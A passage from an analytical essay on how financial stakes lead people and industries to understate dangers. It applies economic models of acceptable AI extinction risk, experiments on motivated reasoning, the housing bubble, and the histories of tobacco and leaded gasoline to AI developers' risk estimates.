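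In Jones's main case, the chance of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under those assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. That yearly amount is more than six times what the four largest American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. The 15.8% figure leaves out future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises it to 29.5%.

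He also ran the calculation 10 million times with randomly varied assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. It is also zero if the starting risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay the same.

This gives another way to test someone who claims to be making an open trade-off. A person who puts the risk at 1% and thinks spending could halve it should want a lot spent, even if they also want AI to go ahead. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% would want about half as much, 8.3% of GDP.

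Lashkari doubted the comparison with Covid. In the pandemic it was clear who was dying and what the precautions were, but it is much less clear what a large budget for AI safety would buy. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also slow AI down, so the choice of how much to spend can't really be separated from the choice of how fast to go. He also questioned the expert surveys behind the risk estimates, citing a critic who called them part of "a well-funded panic campaign". The surveys may well be biased, but Jones assumes a risk of 1%, already far below their medians of 5% and 10%. With his other assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend falls to zero only if the risk is below about 0.24%, so the medians would have to be roughly 20 to 40 times too high to justify spending nothing.

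### Whose gains and whose risks

Jones's first model does count future generations, but it gives them less weight the later they live. With infinite consumption and *γ* = 2, lowering this discount reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount disappears. People who worry about future generations would expect this. If AI also halves the death rate, however, lowering the discount raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because everyone born later would live longer too.

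That second result depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones admits that many people would reject this and that rejecting it would probably lower the limits. Growiec and Prettner (2025) were more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculated that a planner acting for everyone would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove an extinction risk that looks almost negligible, particularly if the planner discounts the future only slightly and AI brings fast growth.

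The model also assumes that the people who run the risk get the gains. Suppose a family's income would grow by 2% a year with or without AI, and AI would not lengthen its members' lives. Their total is 325 either way, so the highest risk they should accept is zero. Many families could be in this position, since most American households hold little of the stock wealth that AI has created so far. Jones writes that AI companies impose huge costs and benefits on others and that their decisions are almost certainly inefficient without intervention. He also told Stanford's economic policy institute, in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

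Governments could tax the gains from AI and share them, and poor people might even have the most to win. At *γ* = 2, a year of life is worth six times annual consumption to the average American, but only 2.5 times their own annual consumption to someone who consumes half as much. If AI brought 10% growth, the poorer person should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, compared with 1.7% for the average American. Poor countries would then have more reason than rich ones to go ahead, provided the growth reached them.

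Sharing the money would not settle whether people consent to the risk. At a risk of 8%, a person with *γ* = 1 would want to go ahead and a person with *γ* = 2 would not. Extinction would kill them both, so no policy can give each the risk they would choose. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper that makes the case for going ahead, argues that every option carries risk. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from conditions that a very capable AI might be able to cure. The paper therefore compares building such an AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness. But a surgeon needs each patient's agreement, and can't operate on a whole ward just because the average patient would benefit. Holding back would also override some people's wishes, notably those of the old and seriously ill, who might well choose to go ahead.

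### The option of waiting

Jones concedes that it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that can learn about a new technology's dangers over time, and finds that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* sets out Joshua Gans's reply that a pause is worthwhile only if people learn something about the harms during it. Otherwise, unless they are very worried, they only postpone the same decision.

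*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that a successful launch would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching at once then gives a higher life expectancy than never launching as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97%, since 40/1,400 is about 3%. Waiting can be better still, but only if safety work lowers the risk in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months when safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and 2.6 years when it cuts the risk by half each year.

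These delays are short because people who might otherwise have lived for centuries die during each year of waiting. If AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops from 97% to 33%. The paper also explicitly leaves out future generations, who would lose nothing comparable from a delay and would gain the most from a lower risk.

Delay may also increase the overall risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress can make humanity safer overall because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology and makes people rich enough to want to spend more on safety. They acknowledge that this fails if policy is bad enough or if acceleration itself adds enough risk. Both conditions matter for AI, since rushed development is one of people's main fears.

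### Halving the estimate

All these calculations take the probability of extinction as given, so they can't show whether anyone estimated it honestly. Suppose a government adviser with a *γ* of 2 expects AI to bring 10% growth and no change in death rates, and the evidence supports an extinction risk of 8%. The adviser would find it very awkward to recommend stopping, and so settles on 4%.

| Estimated risk of extinction | Value of going ahead | Value of stopping | Recommendation |
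|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.92 × 341.7 = 314.3 | 325 | Stop |
| 4% | 0.96 × 341.7 = 328.0 | 325 | Go ahead |

The adviser's report would look like a careful weighing of risks and benefits. The adviser would state a frightening risk openly, compare it with the gains, do the arithmetic correctly and recommend going ahead. But if 8% is right, going ahead is about as bad as accepting a 3.3% chance of extinction with no gain in return.

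Under these assumptions, halving an honest estimate changes the recommendation only if the estimate is between 4.9% and 9.8%. An adviser who started at 20% would still recommend stopping at 10%, and one who started at 3% would have recommended going ahead anyway. If AI halves the death rate, the limit is 29%, so dishonestly lowering an estimate from 8% to 4% doesn't change the decision to go ahead.

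A small error in the estimated yearly risk can do much more damage. Jones's paper also has a simpler model in which society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year adds 10% to consumption and brings some chance of extinction, and society should stop once a year of life is worth more than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, that ratio is 5, and society should never start because a year of life is already worth 6. If the risk is 1%, the ratio is 10, and with *γ* = 1 society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. A society that believed the risk was 1% when it was really 2% would run the AI for 40 years and face a 55% chance of extinction.

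An actor can easily halve an estimate without saying anything false by quoting the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters (2.4% by 2100) instead of its experts (5%).

An actor can also leave the probability alone and change the assumed benefits. At an 8% risk and a *γ* of 2, the adviser could reach "go ahead" by assuming that AI will cut the ordinary death rate by about 7%, from 1% a year to 0.93%. That is a modest assumption for a technology that might transform medicine, and someone could hold it honestly. It would look more suspicious if the adviser added it to the report only after the calculation without it had given "stop".

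## How a financial stake can lower a person's or a group's estimate of danger

The adviser lowered the risk estimate from 8% to 4% because 8% meant recommending a stop. Premise 3 (that actors lower an estimate when a high one would cost them money) is true only if real people do the same. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1950s, and economists have built models of it. The stakes in these experiments are small, and the questions rarely concern anything as serious as a catastrophe.

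### The need for a reason

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the experiments and concluded that people who want a particular answer try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that favour the answer, find some, and feel objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts. If they can't build such a case, they accept the unwelcome answer.

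In one of her experiments, Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while heavy and light consumers among the men believed the article equally. An existing belief that caffeine is harmless probably doesn't explain the women's doubt, because the men had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. The gap between the women also disappeared when the article described the health risk as minor. So the extra doubt appeared only in people who had something serious to lose if the article was true.

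Evidence limits how far people can believe what they want. In one experiment, students saw a man answer every question in a history quiz correctly. Some expected to be his partner in a quiz game, and others expected to play against him. The future opponents rated his ability lower, but still above average because he had a perfect score. They justified the lower rating by deciding that the average student was good at history and that luck mattered a lot in quizzes. People therefore have the most freedom to believe what they want when the evidence is ambiguous. Published estimates of AI risk differ so widely that anyone who prefers a particular answer can find respectable sources to support it.

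People's hopes can also change how they describe a probability without changing their estimate of it. Kunda suspected that in several older experiments people agreed on a probability of, say, 60%, but took it to mean "slightly likely" or "quite likely" depending on what they hoped for. An executive could likewise accept a 10% chance of disaster and sincerely call it remote.

### Two sides of the same lawsuit

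Most people choose their own stakes, so it is hard to tell whether a stake shaped someone's belief or they would have held it anyway. Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, avoided this problem by assigning the stakes at random. They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony, maps and police reports from a Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000, then randomly made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant.

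A Texas judge had read the same file and set an award. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed that award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of it, and wrote down what a fair settlement would be. Each pair then had half an hour to settle for real money, and delay cost them both money. On average, the plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 higher than the defendants, and their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle. The guess matters most here because it concerns a fact and the students had a small incentive to get it right.

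The bias seems to arise while people read the evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a later version of the bargaining experiment in which some pairs learned which side they were on only after reading the case file. Only 6% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew from the start. People who have already formed a view of the evidence apparently can't change it much when they acquire a stake. Babcock and Loewenstein also studied teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where professionals bargained over real salaries. Each side tended to pick comparison districts that favoured its own case.

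These experiments are good evidence that a randomly assigned stake of a few dollars can change a factual estimate. They don't show how much a stake of millions would change it, and people in a lawsuit are explicitly invited to take sides.

### When people dislike the remedy

According to Premise 2, a high estimate of danger is costly because of the response it would require. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested a similar idea, that people doubt a problem more when they dislike the proposed solution.

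In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read the same scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise this century, along with a policy for dealing with it. According to Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), 22% of Republicans agreed with the forecast when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, but 55% agreed when it relied on the free market and green technology. The policy made no difference to the Democrats. However, liberals' responses did depend on the policy's effect in an experiment on violent burglary, described in the Bangor Daily News column *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014). They were much more worried about intruders when they read that gun control would reduce such violence than when they read that it would increase it.

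The forecast of warming and the frequency of burglary don't depend on what anyone proposes to do about them, so the shift in people's estimates is hard to defend. But something other than the cost of the remedy might explain it. A Republican who reads a forecast next to a free-market policy may think its source is friendly and so trust the science more. The participants also had political convictions at stake, not incomes. Campbell and Kay wanted larger samples and more specific methods.

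Other researchers have measured the shift against Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should move a rational person's estimate. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) cites two experiments in which people took an IQ test and then received several rounds of accurate information about how they ranked. They adjusted their estimates too little after bad news and much closer to the right amount after good news. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank was no longer evidence of low intelligence.

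The evidence that money alone biases judgment is mixed. In an experiment by the economist Kai Barron, people who stood to gain only cash treated good and bad news alike. In another experiment, cited by Bénabou, people learned whether they would be buyers or sellers at some future price and then had to predict it. Their predictions leaned toward the price that would benefit them, even though they earned money for accuracy. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists basic questions in the field as open. The evidence that threats to people's self-image distort their judgment is stronger than the evidence that financial threats do. Many jobs involve both, because an engineer who concludes that a product is likely to kill people has to worry about what kind of person he is as well as about his salary.

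### Workers in dangerous jobs

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens asked what would happen if people, such as workers in hazardous industries, could choose their beliefs within limits. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, the workers take a dangerous job because it pays more. They are uncomfortable knowing that they have done something risky, so they persuade themselves that the job is safe and don't buy safety equipment when it becomes available.

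In a purely illustrative example, a man takes a two-year foundry job that pays $4,000 a year more than a safe one. Each year he has a 2% chance of an injury he would pay $100,000 to avoid, which is an average cost of $2,000 a year. He would also worry, and in the first year each percentage point of risk he believes in costs him the equivalent of $600 in peace of mind. If he believes the true 2%, the first year costs him $2,000 in risk and $1,200 in worry, which is less than the extra pay. The job is still worth taking, and so far he is knowingly trading safety for money.

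At the start of the second year, the worker can buy equipment that removes the danger. He will buy it only if he believes that the risk multiplied by $100,000 is at least the price. Believing the risk is any higher would add worry but no protection. It therefore makes sense for him to believe either that the risk is just high enough to justify buying the equipment or that the job is safe.

| Price of equipment | Risk he must believe in to buy it | Cost of the worry plus the equipment | Cost of believing the job is safe | Belief that costs him less |
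|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.5% | $300 + $500 = $800 | $2,000 in injuries | Some danger |
| $1,500 | 1.5% | $900 + $1,500 = $2,400 | $2,000 in injuries | No danger |

Given the true odds, he should buy the equipment at either price. At $1,500 he doesn't, because he would buy it only if he spent the year frightened. Above $1,250, going without it and feeling safe is better for him than buying it and being frightened. A law requiring him to buy it at $1,500 would leave him $500 better off, and he could still feel safe. Akerlof and Dickens used this kind of reasoning to argue for safety legislation.

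The foundry worker's belief depends on the price of the remedy, and Campbell and Kay found the same in a different setting. People are willing to see a danger when the remedy is cheap, but are tempted not to when it is expensive.

People don't consciously choose beliefs to minimise costs, but the evidence on actual workers is a bigger problem for the model. Econlib's *Job Safety* reports a survey of 496 workers in which the proportion who called their job dangerous rose with their industry's injury rate. It was only 24% in the safest industries, such as the making of women's outerwear, which had at most five disabling injuries per million hours worked. It was higher in logging and meat products, which had forty or more. If loggers were persuading themselves that their work was safe, the effect was too weak to remove this difference.

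But loggers see colleagues get hurt. Frequent accidents keep correcting their sense of the danger, and they would have trouble building the credible case that Kunda thought people need. The foundry story is more plausible when the danger is rare or delayed and a worker can go a whole career without seeing it. The survey also doesn't show whether loggers who called the job dangerous still underestimated the danger.

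### How denial spreads through a group

A single deluded worker mostly harms himself. Bénabou asked when one person's denial makes denial more attractive to the next. He imagined a group working on a joint project, in which each member decides whether to keep putting in effort. Effort costs *c*, and each member eventually receives

*θ* × [*α* × own effort + (1 − *α*) × average effort of the others].

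Effort is either 0 or 1. The value of the project, *θ* (theta), is positive if conditions are good and may be negative if they are bad. When it is negative, effort does damage. The share *α* (alpha) measures how much a member's fate depends on his own effort rather than on other people's. Members also feel hope and dread while they wait for the result, and a weight *s* sets how much these feelings matter.

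All members then hear the same public news about the project. If the news is bad, each can accept it and stop working, or put it out of mind and carry on.

In one example, *c* = 1, *α* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.25. The project is worth 10 in good conditions and −10 in bad ones. Everyone initially puts the chance of good conditions at 90%, and then bad news arrives.

Suppose first that all the others face the news and stop. A member who also stops gets 0. If he denies the news, he spends 1 on effort and later loses 2, his fifth of the damage. In the meantime he enjoys expecting to receive 10, and that enjoyment is worth 2.5 to him. His total is −0.5, so he does better by facing the news.

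Now suppose that all the others deny the bad news and keep working. A member who accepts it stops working, but he still loses 8 through their efforts and suffers 2 in dread while he waits, for a total of −10. A member who denies it spends 1 on effort and later loses the full 10, but he has some hope while he waits. He knows that his group habitually forgets bad news and that he may have done so too, so he is only 90% sure that conditions are good. He therefore expects to gain 8, and that hope is worth 2 to him. His total is −9, so he does better to deny the news.

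| | The others face the news | The others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| He faces it | 0 | −10 |
| He denies it | −0.5 | −9 |

Either pattern can therefore last, with realists ending with 0 each and deniers with −9 each. The two groups have identical members, and nobody has pressured a colleague or learned anything from one. Denial lasts because the others' denial worsens each member's prospects, which gives him more to look away from. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

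Both patterns are possible, for some values of *s*, when

(1 − *q*)(*θ*ᴴ − *θ*ᴸ) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*ᴸ),

where *q* is the prior chance of good conditions and *θ*ᴴ and *θ*ᴸ are the project's values in good and bad ones. The right-hand side is the damage that the others' denial does to a member, here 0.8 × 10 = 8. The left-hand side allows for the hope he loses because he can't fully trust his own optimism, here 0.1 × 20 = 2. In this example both patterns can last if *s* is between about 0.19 and 0.30. Below that range everyone faces the news, and above it everyone denies it.

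The effect reverses if misplaced effort helps the others. A losing football team benefits when its players keep believing they can win, and a player who sees his teammates trying has less bad news to avoid facing. This kind of optimism is good morale, and it doesn't spread by making things worse.

The model connects denial to dependence through *α*, the share of a person's outcome that he controls. Someone working entirely alone (*α* = 1) in the same bad conditions would lose 8.5 by denying them, so he would face them. If he controls only a fifth of his outcome (*α* = 0.2), he denies them if everyone around him does. Bénabou concludes that groups are most at risk when their members have few ways out, for example because their pensions, skills or reputations are tied to the firm. Another risk factor he names is new and complex technology that usually pays well but carries a small chance of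 disaster. AI's more worried developers describe their own product in similar terms.

He also shows that denial spreads more easily down a hierarchy than up it. A worker may lose his job if the manager is deluded, while the manager loses little if one worker is, so the worker adopts the manager's attitude to bad news.

This explains how a group of intelligent people could ignore a warning, but it doesn't predict that they will, since the same group can settle into either heeding warnings or ignoring them. Nobody can observe *s* directly. When Bénabou wrote, there was no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, so he relied on accident inquiries and emerging research on the 2008 financial crisis.

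### Finance managers and their own houses

House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks had packaged mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, and the collapse of those securities set off the financial crisis. Many people believed that the bankers had known what was coming and concealed it while they sold the securities. The bankers' public statements couldn't show whether they had known.

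Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied the personal home purchases and sales of mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities. They took the managers' names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced their property deals through public records. A manager who privately expected a crash had good reason to protect his own savings, whatever he told his clients. He might have sold before prices fell or, since few people can time a crash, at least avoided buying more property in 2004–2006.

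The managers did neither. They increased their exposure during the boom, particularly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones, and more so in southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York. Cheng and his co-authors compared them with two groups who had no inside knowledge of housing: share analysts who covered large companies but not housebuilders, and lawyers outside real estate. The managers' property did significantly worse than that of either group. Managers at firms whose shares did badly in the crisis also did particularly badly on their homes.

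Large bonuses might have tempted managers to buy houses despite their doubts, but the share analysts worked for similar firms and probably had rising incomes too. The managers' purchases also weren't noticeably more cautious relative to income than the other groups' purchases, though the income data are noisy. Many managers sold their recent purchases in 2007–2009, which suggests that they had overestimated how long the bonuses would last.

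This is unusually good evidence about what people privately believed (*b*, in the notation used earlier), and it counts against the idea that these managers generally foresaw a crash and hid it. It is weaker evidence that their stake caused their optimism. Cheng and colleagues allow that someone who processed all the available information rationally might also have missed the bubble. They couldn't see whether managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as betting against housing shares. The managers also weren't subprime borrowers (people with poor credit), so what they did with their own houses is little guide to what they thought of subprime loans. Emails from later lawsuits show staff calling some of the securities garbage, but a person can conceal the faults of a product he sells while sincerely believing that the market as a whole is sound.

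Two further findings support a role for the financial stake. Cheng, Raina and Xiong found in a preliminary 2012 draft that real estate lawyers, who worked with property but outside the banks, did better with their own homes than the managers did. Bénabou cites research showing that the banks' analysts had worked out fairly accurately what would happen to the securities if house prices fell. They erred in the forecast, which nobody could yet check, by giving that outcome a very low probability even after prices had begun to fall nationally.

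### Changed minds or changed staff

The managers may have been optimistic about housing before they took the job, since mortgage finance would have attracted people who expected prices to rise and put off those who expected a crash. Bénabou mentions an economic model in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it. This kind of self-selection can make an industry complacent even if nobody in it changes their mind.

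There is good evidence of this sorting in dangerous jobs. Viscusi and O'Connor's *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984) describes earlier findings that workers accept jobs whose risks they don't fully understand, learn about the risks from experience, and quit if the wage doesn't make up for them. Anyone who surveyed the remaining workers would find them fairly calm, and might wrongly conclude that the job had calmed them. The workers who quit had learned from the evidence and acted on it, the opposite of what Akerlof and Dickens assumed.

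Better pay raises the staff's average estimate of danger if it only affects who applies (selection), but should lower it if the money changes people's minds (motivated discounting). To see the effect of selection alone, suppose that potential applicants to a chemical plant estimate the risk of a fatal accident at anywhere from 0% to 10%, evenly spread, and that each would need $10,000 of extra pay for every percentage point. If the plant offers $40,000 extra, everyone with an estimate below 4% applies, and their average estimate is 2%. If it offers $80,000, everyone below 8% applies, and the average is 4%.

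The example works because the accident would hurt only people at the plant. If a catastrophe reached everyone, a worried engineer would be just as likely to die if she had refused the job, so fear for her own life gives her no reason to stay away. She might still refuse because she doesn't want to contribute to the danger, or an employer might prefer to hire people who share its confidence. The resignations from AI companies seem to be more about not wanting to contribute.

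Following the same people over time is a more direct test because it shows whether their own estimates fall or only the firm's average does. The lawsuit experiment rules out selection because participants were assigned to sides at random. No such experiment exists for a real industry, where employers and employees choose each other.

A financial stake can lower a group's estimate of danger by biasing its members' reasoning or by leading the more worried members to leave. Which of these happened may not matter much for a firm's decisions, since a board whose members all sincerely put a danger at 2% will act on that estimate however they reached it. It does matter for the remedy. Better habits of reasoning might correct a person who has talked himself into 2%, but they won't bring back a colleague who thought it was 20%.

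### What accuracy, accountability and attention do

A stake can make people think more carefully, as well as bias them toward the conclusion that suits them. In one set of experiments, people who expected to have to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and stereotypes, and considered more alternatives. This worked only if they knew before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards, just before they gave their judgment, made no difference. Kunda concluded that accountability improves the way people take in information but can't repair it later. Timing also mattered for the students in the lawsuit experiment, where those who learned their side only after reading the file were less biased.

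Accountability also fails when people have no better method available. In one experiment, people who expected to have to justify their predictions paid closer attention to irrelevant details, and so made worse predictions.

The clearest example of a stake making people more attentive uses a puzzle about a hit-and-run accident. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was green, but only 15% of the city's cabs are green. In every 100 similar cases, the witness will correctly report a green cab in 12 and mistake another colour for green in 17, so the chance that the cab really was green is 12 in 29, or 41%. Most people ignore the share of green cabs and give an answer near 80%. When experimenters asked people to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, these people took the share into account and gave much lower estimates when it was small.

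The lawyers were motivated, and they were also closer to the truth. Kunda points out that the experiment can't show whether they searched harder for the right rule or only for a rule that helped their client. The difference matters because the helpful rule might be wrong in another case. A company that finds a real flaw in an alarming study has done something useful, even if it would never have looked for flaws in a reassuring one. Its estimates of danger will still drift downwards, because only the alarming studies lose weight.

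Closer attention doesn't necessarily remove bias. In one experiment, people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them, liked them better and rated their personality more favourably. The extra attention didn't account for the more favourable view. Kunda suggested in 1990 that strong reasons to be accurate might even increase bias in someone who also wants a particular answer, because the extra thought goes into justifying it. A person who would lose a great deal by being wrong might then work hardest at proving himself right. Nobody had seriously tested the idea at the time. In later experiments, people earning money for accuracy still favoured conclusions that suited their own stakes. This shows that a modest reward doesn't cure the bias, but not that it makes the bias worse.

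Some remedies have worked in the laboratory. Babcock and Loewenstein found that telling students in the lawsuit experiment about the bias didn't help, since they mostly expected to find it in the other side. But when students were asked to write down the weaknesses of their own case, only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs who hadn't done it.

Groups can also commit themselves to hearing bad news. In the worked example, a member who doesn't yet know whether conditions are good would give up 1.35 to join the realists instead of the deniers. Denial leaves him worse off by 9 in the one case in ten where the news is bad, and by 0.5 in the other nine, because a group that forgets bad news can never fully enjoy good news. Bénabou argues that this is why organisations set up protections for whistle-blowers and a free press in advance. Once the members have done their work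 and have nothing left to decide, a colleague who reminds them of the bad news only spoils their hopes, and the people who wanted the protections may want to silence her.

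## Tobacco, leaded gasoline and fossil fuels

The experiments on motivated reasoning involved stakes of a few dollars, whereas the companies that sold cigarettes, leaded gasoline and oil had whole industries to lose. Lawsuits and archives have since made many of their private papers public, so historians can compare what people in these industries told the public (*p*) with what they told one another, which is usually the best available evidence of their private beliefs (*b*).

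### Tobacco

Doctors rarely saw lung cancer before 1900. Cigarettes then became cheap, and by 1954 scientists considered it proven that smoking caused the disease, according to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*. Studies that followed smokers and non-smokers over time found that smoking 35 cigarettes a day made a person 40 times more likely to die of lung cancer.

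In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for his employer and wrote that it tended to confirm the link between smoking and cancer. That December the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recounts that they chose to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly. The public relations adviser John Hill persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, and in 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, as *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes.

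The tobacco companies announced the committee in January 1954 in an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products did not injure health.

In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured North America to learn what their colleagues thought, and reported that everyone they met, with one exception, believed that smoking causes lung cancer. This is unusually direct evidence of *b*, since the visitors had no reason to make the Americans look bad and weren't writing for the public.

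A 1969 tobacco industry document contains the line "Doubt is our product", as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* traces the document to the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In 1972 Fred Panzer, who worked for the industry's lobby group, told its president that for nearly twenty years the strategy had been to create doubt about the health charge against smoking "without actually denying it", according to the court complaint on SourceWatch. A company can follow this strategy without stating a false probability, as long as it keeps the public's estimate of the risk vague.

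The research money also won the industry allies among academic scientists. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the whole programme depended on creating conflicts of interest between the two. The companies also offered governments voluntary codes on labelling and marketing. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, which shows that the companies knew these codes didn't work and valued them for heading off real regulation.

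The American government sued the tobacco companies in 1999, and in 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that they had broken a racketeering law written with organised crime in mind. She dated the conspiracy to the Plaza Hotel meeting, CNNMoney (2006) reported. An appeals court upheld part of her ruling, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from either side, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. The corrections she had ordered the companies to publish appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, some 64 years after the Plaza meeting, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

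By then the companies' lawyers had changed their argument. Robert Proctor, a historian at Stanford, told Medical Xpress that the industry was now claiming that "everyone knew but no one had proof", so smokers had only themselves to blame. That claim treats decades of smoking as a risk customers knowingly accepted. It is hard to reconcile with the 1969 document, because the companies would not have needed to create doubt if their customers already knew the truth.

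Governments relied on tobacco too. In Britain around 1950, tobacco duty supplied about 15% of central government revenue. Iain Macleod, the health minister, wrote to a Treasury colleague in January 1954 that the welfare state and much else depended on smoking. A few weeks later he told Parliament that a relationship between smoking and lung cancer must be regarded as established, but that the time had not come for official warnings.

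Revenue probably made delay more comfortable, but some of the official caution was honest disagreement about what counts as proof. Berridge (2007) notes in *Medicine and the Public* that the pathologist Ernest Kennaway pointed to cigarettes in the 1940s, and that his work carried little weight because doctors didn't yet accept statistical correlation as a way of explaining disease.

The fear of losing revenue was also partly mistaken. In rich countries, a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts sales by about 4%. Suppose 70p of a £1 packet is tax and the government adds another 10p. It then collects 80p on 96% of the old sales, or about 77p for every packet previously sold. Smoking falls and revenue rises by nearly 10%. A government that depends on tobacco tax can therefore gain from tax rises that reduce smoking, though it would lose money if people stopped smoking altogether.

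### Leaded gasoline

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) found that tetraethyl lead, a lead compound, stopped engines from "knocking" and let them produce more power. GM, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey brought it to market, and in 1924 a new company, the Ethyl Corporation, took over sales. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), which draws on government archives, is the main source on what the companies knew about using lead in gasoline.

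Warnings about leaded gasoline began before it went on sale. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, wrote to the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and mentioned several serious poisonings during early production. An official proposed an investigation, but the head of the division that would have done it objected that it might take a year and suggested relying on industry for the data. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, wrote to DuPont, and Thomas Midgley, the GM engineer who had discovered the lead additive, replied. Midgley admitted that nobody had gathered experimental data but was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

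He was confident before he had any evidence, and his conclusion was the one his employer needed. It seems more likely that this interest led him to underestimate the risk than that he lied, since a liar would have had little reason to volunteer that he had no data.

GM knew that people would distrust a study of its own, so it paid the federal Bureau of Mines to do one. In September 1923 the Bureau agreed to issue no progress reports to the press. From June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to GM for comment, and by the end of that summer it had to submit them for approval. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" even in their letters to each other, in case one leaked. But in July 1924 GM's director of research told the American Medical Association that the unpublished results would show no danger from exhaust fumes.

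In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's lead-processing plant in New Jersey died and 35 more suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. A supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. The Bureau of Mines released its reassuring findings the day after the fifth death. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded gasoline anyway. The New York Times later found more than 300 poisonings in two years at a DuPont plant that its workers called the House of the Butterflies, after the insects they hallucinated.

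Midgley met the press that autumn, washed his hands in the pure fluid and said he was taking no chance at all. Yet he had spent part of the previous year in Florida recovering from lead poisoning. He can hardly have thought the fluid harmless, but someone who privately feared it would not normally wash his hands in it. Like the finance managers who bought second homes at the top of the housing market, he put himself at risk, so simple concealment does not describe his behavior well.

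In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference, and Ethyl suspended sales of its lead additive. Frank Howard, speaking for the companies, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that the country's progress depended on it. H. C. Parmelee, who edited an engineering magazine, called the casualties negligible compared with those in many other industries. The additive's defenders openly weighed the workers' deaths, which nobody could deny, against its benefits, but the companies conceded no danger to the public.

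Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official whom public health workers trusted as independent, was secretly a paid consultant to Ethyl. In an unsigned editorial in the American Journal of Public Health, he had reported evidence of "complete safety" for the public. A week before the conference, he wrote privately to Royd Sayers, who had led the Bureau of Mines study, about a colleague who thought the only way to control lead was to stop the public from using it. Hayhurst said he quite agreed, but that such restrictions would stop human progress and that the country had to go ahead "if we are to survive among the nations". Putting the gains ahead of the danger might have been defensible, but his editorial had not told readers that there was a danger.

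### The Kehoe rule

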